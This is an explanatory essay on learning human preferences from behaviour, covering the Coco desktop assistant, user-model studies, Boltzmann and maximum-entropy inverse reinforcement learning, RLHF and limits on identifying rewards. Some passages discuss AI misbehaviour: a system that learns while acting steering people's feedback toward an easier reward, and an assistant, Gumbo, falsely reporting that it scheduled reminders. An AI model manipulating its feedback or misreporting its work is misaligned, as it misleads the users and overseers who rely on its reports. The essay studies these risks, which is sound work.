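# Learning human preferences by observation, and how the observation can be gamed

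## What it means to learn preferences by watching people

In preference learning by observation, an artificial intelligence system works out what a person wants from what the person does. The evidence may be a route the person drives, a draft the person deletes or a pop-up the person closes. Researchers turned to this approach because writing the goal down in advance goes wrong so often. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual sequence: a designer writes a simple score that seems to capture the task, the machine finds an easy way to score well without doing what the designer meant, and the designer adds another clause. Behaviour carries more information about what people want, and they supply it all day without extra effort. However, a system that acts while it learns can affect the behaviour it learns from.

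### Coco, a system that watches a desktop

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents Coco, an assistant that runs in a loop on a person's computer, watching the screen and learning when that person would welcome help.

1. Coco takes screenshots, along with the clicks and keystrokes between them, and drops frames that barely differ from the last one it kept.
2. A language model that can read images, which Shao and colleagues call the Observer Agent, goes through a few seconds of this material together with notes from its memory. It writes a short account of what has happened, a guess at the person's immediate goal, a reason, and a yes or no on whether to offer help.
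3. That output goes into long-term memory. The next round draws on the most recent entries and on the most relevant general claims about the person.
4. After a yes, another model prepares the help, and a small pop-up appears with a brief description and a button, "Help me with this".
5. Coco records the reaction: 1 if the person engages, 0 if the person dismisses the pop-up or lets it fade.
6. When the computer is idle, the observer model goes back over the record, corrects the decisions that turned out wrong and distils rules about this person, which join its instructions. (In another version the corrections adjust a small add-on set of the model's weights.)

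Step 5 is not enough on its own, because a system that learns only from responses to its offers can avoid every refusal by offering nothing. So the model also scans the record for moments when Coco offered nothing and the person then got stuck, repeated the same operation or opened a chatbot, and it marks the missing offer as a mistake. Shao and colleagues concede that these are possible openings for help that the person has never confirmed.

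The rules become more specific over time. By the second day of one author's week with Coco, the model had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant a chance to help. By the fifth, it had learned that help was welcome when the author was filling in a TODO but not when scrolling through the whole document.

Ten participants used Coco for a week during their ordinary computer work, and Shao and colleagues scored it with a measure called F1. F1 combines precision, the share of offers that the person accepts, with recall, the share of the person's needs that the system catches:

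F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A thumbs-up on a suggestion counted as a hit. A thumbs-down, a dismissal or an ignored pop-up counted as a false alarm, and a request that the person made while Coco was silent counted as a miss. The macro-average F1, which weights each participant equally, rose from 0.199 to 0.515. A system that makes eight errors in a day scores 0.2 with one hit and 0.5 with four. On the first day, six of the ten participants had a score of zero because Coco had made them no helpful suggestions. All six later received some that they rated helpful.

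That is a large improvement for a week, though it is less clear what improved. The study had no comparison group using a version of Coco that did not learn, so some of the rise may come from people getting used to Coco. For example, someone who gets into the habit of waiting for the pop-up instead of typing a request reduces the number of misses counted. One participant began studying with quiz questions after Coco suggested them, and over the following days Coco became better calibrated to the habit. Shao and colleagues present this as a good outcome, and it may well be, but it also involved the person adapting to the system.

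F1 can also be high for a system that offers help indiscriminately, as the study's simulated test shows. A language model played four invented people who wanted different amounts of help, and adaptation raised the best average F1 for the three observer models from below 0.19 to 0.483, 0.433 and 0.349. But one of the invented people wanted help at 192 of 237 test moments. The label counts that Shao and colleagues publish imply that always offering help would give an average F1 of 0.44 across the four people, higher than two of the three adapted models. Its accuracy would be only about a third, compared with 0.78 for the best-scoring adapted model. A rise in F1 should therefore be checked against other measures before it is taken as evidence that a model knows a person better.

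### Written claims about a person

Coco's general claims about its user come from an earlier method. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of a person made of plain sentences, each with a confidence score. One module generates sentences from screenshots or email, another retrieves older sentences on the same subject, and a third revises them. The system inferred from the first author's screen that he periodically looked at ice cream recipes while writing, with confidence 6 out of 10. In the worked example, the system revises this to "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with confidence 10, after evidence that he had also messaged recipes to a colleague during a meeting.

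Such a model is attractive because a person can read it and object. Eighteen participants each fed in 200 of their emails and judged a sample of the resulting sentences. They marked 76% as accurate, including every sentence with top confidence. Shaikh and colleagues also checked whether confidence matched truth, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth (1 if the sentence is true, 0 if false). A perfect score is 0, and giving every sentence 50% confidence scores 0.25. The email test scored 0.17. A five-day trial with five people, in which the system watched their screens, gave 79% accuracy but a Brier score of 0.28. That is worse than the flat 50%, so the confidence scores in this trial were a poor guide to which sentences to believe. Most of the error came from too little confidence in true sentences, which is safer than too much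 confidence in false ones.

Both studies are small, but assistants that act for people are now consumer products. OpenAI promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that its Dots will "learn what matters to you". Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, who had previously needed a $100 plan. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up its rival assistant, Muse, within a month and a half, and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day.

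### Preference, reward function, return and policy

Suppose a system orders the food for someone who lives alone. The person's *preference* is a ranking of outcomes, in which a week of mostly home-cooked dinners comes above a week of mostly pizza. A preference is distinct from what someone chooses or says, so the ranking can still hold on a night when the person comes home tired and orders pizza.

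A *reward function* assigns numbers to outcomes, say 3 for a cooked dinner and 1 for a pizza. The *return* is the total reward over a period, so a week of five cooked dinners and two pizzas returns 17. Researchers often give later rewards less weight by using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. (Armstrong and colleagues assign the number to a complete history of events, so their "reward function" gives the return directly.) A *policy* is a rule for what the system does in each situation, such as ordering vegetables on Sunday and offering pizza when the calendar shows a late meeting. The system must infer the reward function from behaviour and then find a policy with a high expected return.

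Coco fits this scheme, except that Shao and colleagues formally define the best policy as the one that collects the most discounted feedback, and in Coco the feedback is the 1 or 0 of step 5. That sum doesn't measure whether the help improved the person's afternoon. A click is evidence about a preference, and a system that treats it as the reward itself no longer distinguishes the choice made on the tired Thursday from the person's ranking.

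### What counts as evidence

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) interprets most forms of human behaviour as a choice, often an unspoken one, from a set of options. To learn from a choice, the system needs to know what else the person could have done and what course of events each option corresponds to. Someone who switches a robot off chooses to have it stand still from that moment rather than carry on, so the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do was worse than doing nothing. The system can also learn from shoes lined up at the front door, since somebody took the trouble to line them up. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this approach to model demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and switching off.

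| Evidence | What the person does | What the system takes the alternatives to be |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Carries out the task | Every other way of carrying it out |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two results | The other result |
| Rating | Gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The opposite verdict |
| Click | Opens an offer | Dismissing or ignoring it |
| Screen activity | Works as usual | Working differently, or on something else |

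The rows differ in how much the system has to guess about the person's alternatives. In a comparison, the system shows both options. In a demonstration, it has to assume what the alternatives were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that assuming the wrong set may lead to the wrong conclusion about the reward. Coco, for example, counts an ignored pop-up as a refusal. This assumes that the person saw it and could have clicked, but they may have been looking at another monitor or away from the computer. Screen activity gives even less indication of the alternatives, and Shao and colleagues instruct the model behind Coco's memory not to take visible content as proof of a lasting preference.

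### Learning before acting, and learning while acting

Armstrong and colleagues note that learning a reward function and acting on it are usually separate stages. The food system might watch for a month, estimate what the person wants, and only then start ordering. The estimate may be poor, but the system's orders cannot have distorted the evidence, because the system collected all of it before ordering anything.

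The system could instead order from the first day and revise its estimate as it goes. Each order would then change what is in the fridge, which changes what the person eats and so what the system observes next. There are good reasons to accept this. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) argues that an assistant that learns while it helps can reduce only the uncertainty that affects its decisions. People also change, so an estimate fixed after a month would become outdated. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a model in which an assistant and a person act together over many rounds for a shared reward, and the person's preference can differ from one round to the next. ChatGPT already learns while in use. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a memory that picks up preferences, projects and constraints, built for hundreds of millions of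 users over several years.

The drawback is that the person's feedback becomes what Armstrong and colleagues call an "optimisation *target*". A system that maximises a reward function it is still learning can do well by serving the person better, or by bringing about feedback that points to a reward function that is easier to satisfy. If pizza is easier to deliver than good vegetables, the system can gain by asking about dinner on Thursday nights, when the person tends to want pizza.

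Coco learns while acting, since it learns from reactions to its own pop-ups. But it is less exposed to this problem than its formal objective would suggest, because the update in step 6 corrects past decisions one at a time. The update does not search for a series of pop-ups that would leave the person easier to please, as a system trained directly on the discounted sum might. Coco's policy does control which evidence exists, because a person can't accept or decline an offer that never appears.

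### Two directions of observation

The system observes the person to estimate their preferences, while the person observes the system to judge how far to rely on it. Either observation can mislead, and someone or something may benefit when it does.

Several things can distort the system's view of the person. People may behave differently because they know they are being watched. One participant in the trial by Shaikh and colleagues wondered at first about having to be careful, but stopped caring after a day. Outsiders can also plant evidence. In the email test, a phishing message led the system to infer, with fairly high confidence, an interest that the recipient did not have, and Shaikh and colleagues expect that attackers could do the same on purpose. Finally, the system can distort its own evidence through the questions it asks and the options it shows.

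The person's view of the system is much narrower. A Coco user sees pop-ups, finished results, a log of recent activity and a page of learned preferences, which the model writes by condensing its working rules. Several participants told Shao and colleagues that they wanted to see more of what Coco had learned. The view can also be false. One participant received a message from Gumbo, the assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built on their user model, saying that it had scheduled reminders so that he could watch a college sports game during working hours. Gumbo had no access to the computer's notifications and had scheduled nothing. The underlying model had produced a false sentence, as language models sometimes do, and nothing suggests that Gumbo would have been rewarded for it. But a system whose reward depends on approval is rewarded as much for a convincing report as for the work, as long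 as nobody checks.

When a participant gave Coco a thumbs-up, Coco used the click to learn about the person's preferences, and the click also counted toward the F1 score used to evaluate Coco. If a suggestion looks better than it is, the system wrongly infers that the person wants more like it, and its score rises when it shouldn't. Trust in such a system is warranted only if it is caused by the system's actual disposition to do what the person relies on it to do, so that the trust would fall if the system became less trustworthy.

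## How a system infers preferences from choices

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and the system looks for a policy with a high return, usually by trial and error. In *inverse* reinforcement learning, the system observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a definition that Stuart Russell gave in 1998. The system has records of what someone did in various circumstances and what that person could perceive, along with a model of the environment. From these it has to determine the reward function that the person was optimising. The model is usually a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another.

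### The margin rule

Andrew Ng and Russell published the first machine-learning algorithms for this problem in 2000. If the person acts optimally, each action they take must be at least as good as the alternatives under their true reward function. This condition excludes very little. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that a reward of zero in every state satisfies it, since every action is then equally good.

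Ng and Russell therefore needed a way to choose among the reward functions that remained. As Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, they looked for the one under which the person's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Course notes from Brown University (2024) set the rule out as an optimisation, which comes to this:

maximise Σₛ [Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, best other action)] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|, with every |R(s)| at most R_max

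Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then acting as the person does. The cap R_max is necessary because doubling every reward would otherwise double the margin. The λ term penalises large rewards, which favours reward functions that are zero in most states.

Suppose a person chooses between a salad and a burger at lunch. If they always order the salad, the rule gives salad the highest reward allowed and burger the lowest, provided λ is small. If they order salad twice and then a burger, both dishes can be optimal only if they have the same reward, which makes the margin zero. The rule cannot be used to infer that this person likes salad better but sometimes has a burger anyway.

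Ziebart and colleagues say such cases arise often, because people act imperfectly and the system's model leaves out things that mattered to them. A 2006 refinement by Nathan Ratliff and colleagues required a wider margin over behaviour that differed more from the person's, but it still needed one reward function under which the observed behaviour was clearly the best.

### The Boltzmann formula

The usual repair is to assume that people choose better options more often, without always choosing the best one. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of choosing option a is proportional to exp(β R(a)). Dividing by the sum over all the options makes the probabilities add up to 1:

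P(a) = exp(β R(a)) / Σ_b exp(β R(b))

The number β measures how closely the person's choices follow reward. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose any option, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best one approaches 1. With two options, the odds of choosing the better one are exp(β × the difference in reward). If its reward is higher by 1, the person chooses it 88% of the time when β is 2 and 62% of the time when β is 0.5.

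Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from a fairly weak assumption. The observer knows only that the person's choices are, on average, within some amount ε of the best available. The Boltzmann formula is the most spread-out set of probabilities that fits this, so using it adds as few assumptions as possible to what the observer knows. A less careful person has a larger ε, which gives a smaller β.

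Now the system can learn from the lunch orders. Hypothesis 1 says that salad is worth 1 and burger 0, and hypothesis 2 says the reverse. The system starts with even odds and sets β to 2. The person orders a salad, which has a probability of 0.88 under hypothesis 1 and 0.12 under hypothesis 2. By Bayes' rule, the system multiplies its prior probability for each hypothesis by these numbers and rescales:

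P(hypothesis 1) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

| Orders so far | P(hypothesis 1) with β = 2 | P(hypothesis 1) with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Salad | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Salad, salad | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Salad, salad, burger | 0.88 | 0.62 |

With β = 2, each salad multiplies the odds on hypothesis 1 by e², or about 7.4, and each burger divides them by the same amount. The burger therefore cancels one salad, returning the odds to what they were after the first order. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, so it takes four salads to change the odds as much as one does with β = 2.

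The designer's choice of β matters a lot when there is little data. If the person's real β is 0.5 but the system assumes 2, then after one choice of salad the system assigns 88% probability to a conclusion that should get only 62%.

### Bayesian and maximum-entropy versions

Choosing lunch is a single decision, but most behaviour is a sequence in which one action sets up the next. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir extended the Bayesian update to sequences by replacing the immediate reward in the formula with the total return the person can still achieve after the action. Unlike the margin rule, their method does not require the person to be infallible, and it gives a probability for every reward function instead of a single answer.

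Their example shows why inferring a single reward function can mislead. A person keeps going back to repeat an action that leads at random to one of three places. A high reward at any one of the three would explain this. Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case: when the person acts optimally and the system knows the whole policy, it returns the most probable reward function under a prior that expects most rewards to be close to zero. If there are several good explanations, the most probable one may be a poor guide to the rest.

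A system that has to act while uncertain can average over the reward functions it considers possible. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that is optimal for the average reward function has the smallest expected loss. After the system sees the person choose salad once, the average reward is 0.88 for salad and 0.12 for burger, so it orders salad. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method learned from imperfect agents, including some that had not finished learning the task. It inferred rewards and policies that were closer to the truth than those from the algorithm from 2000.

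The proofs assume, however, that the demonstrator is trying to maximise reward and is not experimenting, and that the demonstrator's policy stays the same over time, whatever has happened before. An assistant that changes its user's habits breaks the second assumption.

Ziebart and colleagues found a different fault in the Bayesian version, which comes from applying the formula one action at a time. Imagine three equally good routes from A to B. At the first junction, the driver can turn onto route 3 or onto a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. Both turns lead to equally good routes, so the formula gives each turn a probability of 50%, which leaves routes 1 and 2 with 25% each. If drivers actually use all three routes equally often, route 3 appears less popular than the formula predicts, and the system wrongly infers that drivers dislike it.

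Their maximum-entropy method applies the exponential to whole routes:

P(route) ∝ exp(θ · f)

The vector f counts the features of the route, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and the weights θ determine how much each feature adds to the reward. Equally good routes now get equal probabilities, however the roads branch. Among all distributions over routes with the same average feature counts as the drivers' routes, this formula gives the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one.

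To find the weights, the system starts with a guess and calculates the average feature counts those weights would produce. If the drivers covered more interstate miles than predicted, it raises the weight on interstate miles, and it keeps adjusting the weights until the predicted counts match the drivers' counts. When each action has only one possible outcome, as with turns on a road network, the search cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

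Ziebart and colleagues tried this on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They fitted each method to a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. In the test, each method was given the start and end of each trip.

| Method | Average share of the route predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the route predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
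| Margin (Ratliff's version) | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann formula, action by action (better of two variants) | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy predicted nearly 80% of the distance correctly and about half of the trips almost completely. (Rawat and Rust mistakenly describe the first figure as the share of paths predicted correctly.) It scored highest on both measures, but only slightly above the action-by-action formula. Unlike the Bayesian version, it returns only one set of weights, so it doesn't show how uncertain the system should be.

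When actions have random outcomes, the 2008 method can mistake luck for choice, which biases it towards risky behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the person's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning has since been used well beyond taxis. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps fitted a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, which improved its measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

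### Comparisons and corrections

Much of the evidence that systems learn from today consists of comparisons. If a person sees two results, A and B, and picks one, the set of options has two members. Dividing the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula by exp(β R(A)) gives

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β R(A)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(A) − R(B)]))

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, and it is the standard model behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called the reward model learns to score each answer. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer) over all the pairs. Developers normally set β to 1, which fixes the units of the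 score. They then train the language model to write answers that score well.

The gap between two answers' scores depends on how much people disagree. If 75 people out of 100 choose answer A over answer B, the best-fitting gap is log(75/25), or about 1.1. The gap is the same whether the other 25 chose B by mistake or because they want something different.

When a person corrects a robot by pushing its arm off the planned path, the options are all the pushes the person could have made. Learning from corrections takes an extra step because a push has no reward of its own. Jeon and colleagues therefore translate each push into a complete motion that keeps the planned start and end, passes through the point to which the person moved the arm, and bends smoothly in between. The person has then chosen one motion over the motions that other pushes would have produced, and the Boltzmann formula applies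 as before.

What the system can learn from a choice depends heavily on the options the person had. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. A comparison between two paths that both end at the goal can teach the robot to keep off the rug, but it gives no information about the goal. A demonstration does give information about the goal, because the person could have gone somewhere else. A correction gives none, because the path ends at the goal however the person pushes the robot.

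Treating all of these as approximately rational choices from a set, which Jeon and colleagues call reward-rational choice, also lets the system combine different kinds of evidence. For each candidate reward function, it can calculate the probability of each piece of evidence and multiply these probabilities together.

### How economists infer preferences and beliefs

Economists have worked on the same problem for longer. Daniel McFadden's models of single choices date from the 1970s, and in the 1980s John Rust and others developed *dynamic discrete choice*, in which each choice affects later ones. Rawat and Rust show that the two traditions use very similar mathematics but explain inconsistent behaviour differently.

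In the economists' models, the person always picks the best option, but part of the reward is invisible to the observer. The person compares R(salad) + ε₁ with R(burger) + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ represent hidden influences such as the day's appetite. If these hidden parts vary independently according to a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability of ordering salad is exactly the Boltzmann formula, with β equal to 1 divided by the distribution's scale. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the equivalence also holds for sequences. The economists' model and the later form of the maximum-entropy model imply the same policy, so an observer cannot distinguish between them from any record of states and actions.

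The system's best response depends on which explanation is right. If the burger was a slip, the system should keep offering salad. If the person had skipped breakfast and wanted something heavier, the burger was the right lunch, and the system should learn to recognise such days.

Economists also try to infer what the person believes. Someone who prefers burgers may order a salad because they expect a long queue at the grill. The full model has three unknowns: the reward function, the discount factor and the person's beliefs about what each action will lead to. Choices alone can't determine all three, so researchers have to assume some of them. Often they assume *rational expectations*, meaning the person's beliefs match the true probabilities. They can then estimate those probabilities from data and solve for the reward.

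Sometimes it makes more sense to assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe work by Axel Anderson and colleagues (including Rust) on professional tennis players. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the researchers set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. They could then infer what the servers believed about the effect of serving in each direction, and they argue that mistaken beliefs explain why the players served suboptimally.

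Computer scientists often assume, without saying so, that people have rational expectations, meaning that their beliefs about the environment match how it actually behaves. According to Rawat and Rust, methods that learn rewards directly from recorded events, without modeling the environment, make this unstated assumption. If a person chooses salad because they wrongly believe the queue at the grill is long, such a system will infer that they like salad.

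### When to learn a reward and when to copy

A system could avoid most of these difficulties by copying the person, which means learning to predict what they do in each state and doing the same without inferring why. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives highway driving as a case where the crudest form of copying fails, because the traffic is different every time and a car can't repeat an expert's path. Copying the expert's reactions works better, but it can still fail when conditions change. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that even a slight change in the environment is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function carries over.

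An experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues, which Rawat and Rust describe, shows the difference between imitating demonstrations and inferring a reward function from them. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot from demonstrations and then disabled two of its legs. The version that had learned by imitation failed completely, but with a reward function extracted from the demonstrations, the robot could learn a new crawling gait.

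Economists also infer preferences to predict what people would do in conditions that haven't been observed. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so past behaviour gives little direct indication of what people would do under a lower tax. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate other taxes. They found that a lower tax on cars combined with a higher tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

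A learned reward also lets the system do better than the person it watched. If the person orders salad on two days and a burger on the third, a system that copies them would order a burger about one day in three. A system that infers a preference for salad would order salad every day, which is an improvement if the burger was a slip.

A system can sometimes perform about as well as an expert without learning the expert's true reward. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from the car ahead. Their algorithm chooses weights under which the expert does better than every policy found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats this until the expert's advantage is very small. A mixture of these policies can match the expert's average feature totals, and it then performs about as well as the expert under the true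 weights.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a more general result for the maximum-entropy model. It uses the logarithm of the person's choice probabilities as the reward. For someone who orders salad two-thirds of the time and a burger the rest, salad gets −0.41 and burger −1.10. This artificial reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly. It also gives the right difference in value between any two policies, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. The system needs to know more than how the person behaves only if one of these changes or somebody wants to interpret the reward itself.

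An assistant that acts for someone changes its environment by acting, and the reward function it has learned may not work in the changed environment. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car trained on city data may fail on country roads if its learned reward reflects how city traffic moves as well as what drivers want.

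## What behaviour leaves undetermined

A reward function is *identifiable* from some kind of evidence if an unlimited supply of that evidence would rule out every other candidate. More often, several candidates survive, and the reward function is only partially identifiable. More data of the same kind can't resolve this uncertainty, unlike in the lunch example, where the system had seen three orders and could have waited for a fourth. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which candidates survive for demonstrations, comparisons and other common kinds of evidence. They made the generous assumptions that the system has infinite data and the right model of how the person chooses.

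When several reward functions fit the observed behaviour, the differences between them matter only if they would lead the system to act differently. If cooking tonight is the best choice under two of them, the system can use either one.

### Ambiguity that does no harm

Suppose a person comes home to an empty fridge. They can order a pizza, which is worth 1 to them, or go shopping and then cook. The shopping is worth 0 and the cooked dinner 3. A second reward function adds 2 for filling the fridge and takes the 2 off again at dinner, whatever the person eats. Shopping is now worth 2 and cooking 1. The total is still 3, so shopping and cooking is the best choice under both reward functions, and nobody can tell which one is the person's own by watching them.

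This is an example of *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and define a new reward function:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows action a, and γ is the discount factor. In the example, γ is 1, a full fridge has a potential of 2, and every other state has a potential of 0. Over a complete course of events, the potential added when the person enters a state is subtracted when they leave it. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential, which the person's choices cannot change.

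*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that observed behaviour determines the reward function in maximum-entropy models, with two exceptions, if the starting conditions and the effects of actions are fixed. The exceptions are potential shaping and the rewards for situations that never arise, such as eating a dish that no restaurant within reach serves.

Comparisons can determine slightly more. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine the total return up to an added constant, provided the person compares whole courses of events and makes mistakes exactly as the Boltzmann formula predicts. The frequency with which the person picks A over B gives the difference between their returns, just as 75 choices out of 100 gave a gap of 1.1 in the earlier example. Adding 10 to every return would not change the differences or any decisions.

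A person who never makes a mistake supplies less information than one who sometimes does, because their choices show only the order of their preferences. If they always pick a cooked dinner over pizza and pizza over toast, the system still doesn't know whether they would rather have pizza for certain or try a recipe that is equally likely to end in a cooked dinner or toast. Skalse and colleagues caution that the result for noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Real people's mistakes may not follow the assumed form.

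### When the setting changes

Problems arise when the system uses a learned reward function in a new situation. Suppose it has recorded the shaped rewards from the fridge example as numbers attached to actions, with 2 for a trip to the shop when the fridge is empty. Then the shop runs out of food. A trip now achieves nothing, so the person would order pizza. But the system still counts 2 for every trip, so it keeps going back to the empty shop. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) argues that shaping can make a learned reward function unreliable in this way once actions have different effects. The experiment with the four-legged robot, where the reward function did carry over, comes from the same paper.

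The ambiguity is worse when the reward depends on chance. Suppose a restaurant's courier delivers the food hot half the time and cold half the time, and the person's orders depend only on the average reward. Hot food might be worth 2 and cold food 0, or hot food might be worth −98 and cold food 100. The average is 1 in both cases, so both reward functions predict the same orders. If the restaurant then hires a courier who always delivers the food hot, a delivery is worth 2 under the first function and −98 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, if an action's reward depends on its outcome and the odds of the outcomes change, the old evidence places no limit on the learned reward for that action.

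We reject −98 for hot food because of what we know about food, but nothing in the order history rules it out.

A designer can at least measure how large a loss this ambiguity could cause. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the *feasible set*, which contains every reward function that fits the evidence. For each option available to the system, they find the largest loss that any reward function in the set would imply, and they choose the option where that loss is smallest. If even that loss is too big, the evidence is too weak for the purpose, and the designer must gather more or accept weaker guarantees.

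### Separating what people want from how they choose

Everything so far assumes that the system has the right model of how the person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They again assume unlimited data, so the system already knows what the person would do in every situation.

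The argument begins with the claim that behaviour has two hidden causes, the person's reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the person's good sense, biases and lapses. The system is given the policy π and has to infer a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy π. For example, the planner could ignore the reward function and always output π. So without some assumption about the planner, behaviour gives no information about reward.

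The lunch orders show how this works in a less artificial case. A person who values salad at 1 and a burger at 0, with β = 2, orders salad 88% of the time. Now imagine someone who values a burger at 1 and salad at 0 but chooses perversely, with β = −2, so that they pick the worse option more often:

P(salad) = exp(−2 × 0) / [exp(−2 × 0) + exp(−2 × 1)] = 1 / 1.135 = 0.88

The two people have the same probability of choosing salad, salad, burger, about 0.09, and their probabilities also match for every longer sequence. In the earlier example, the system assigned an 88% probability to the person preferring salad only because the designer had set β to 2. If the system had started with equal probabilities for β = 2 and β = −2, it would still assign a 50% probability to the person preferring salad after observing a million lunches.

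If the system orders salad every day and the person values burgers, the person loses 1 per lunch, the most they could lose. Tossing a coin loses 0.5 on average under either hypothesis, and no other policy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show more generally that, whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half of the worst possible. Under the rule that Lazzati and Metelli propose, the system would toss the coin.

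### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists also face endless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. A salad lover sounds simpler, by that standard, than a burger lover with a perverse streak. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

Running the planner on the reward function yields the policy, so a program for any fitting pair is almost a program for π. No pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself. But some absurd pairs need only π and a line or two of code:

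- The person wants nothing, so every reward is 0, and acts out π as a fixed habit.
- The person plans perfectly, and the reward is 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else.
- The person always takes the worst action, and the reward is −1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else.

These pairs are about as simple as possible. If the person plans perfectly and is rewarded for whatever they do, the pizza on the tired Thursday was exactly what they wanted. A sensible account has to describe when tiredness or temptation affects the person and by how much. For example, psychologists have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers can change what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account needs numbers for all of these biases, which makes it longer.

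Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are close to the minimum length, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer, based on evidence that human judgements of rationality are complicated and variable. The problem of the reversed reward function doesn't depend on this conjecture. Reversing the signs of the reward function and the planner in the sensible pair takes only a few more characters of code, so even if that pair were the simplest of all, its exact opposite would be nearly as simple.

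### Replies to the argument

People work out each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern what counts as roughly rational and which desires are likely. A designer could build the same assumptions into a system, and that would be enough for the lunch orders, because nobody thinks a person would pick the lunch they like less seven times out of eight. The assumptions help less where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and an experiment in which some participants changed their view of which choice was rational after hearing an argument about it.

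Another reply is to watch the person in more environments. This helps with shaping and luck, since a few weeks with the punctual courier would show what hot food is worth. But it doesn't reveal the planner, because the perverse burger lover would order like the salad lover in every canteen.

Watching more people can help if the designer also declares a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. With sufficiently varied demonstrators, this can recover the right set of reward functions even when no demonstrator is close to optimal. Suppose the designer declares that the person at lunch loses at most 0.2 per meal. They lose 0.12 on average if they value salad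 and 0.88 if they value burgers, so the burger hypothesis is ruled out. This conclusion depends on the limit, which has to come from somewhere other than the lunch orders.

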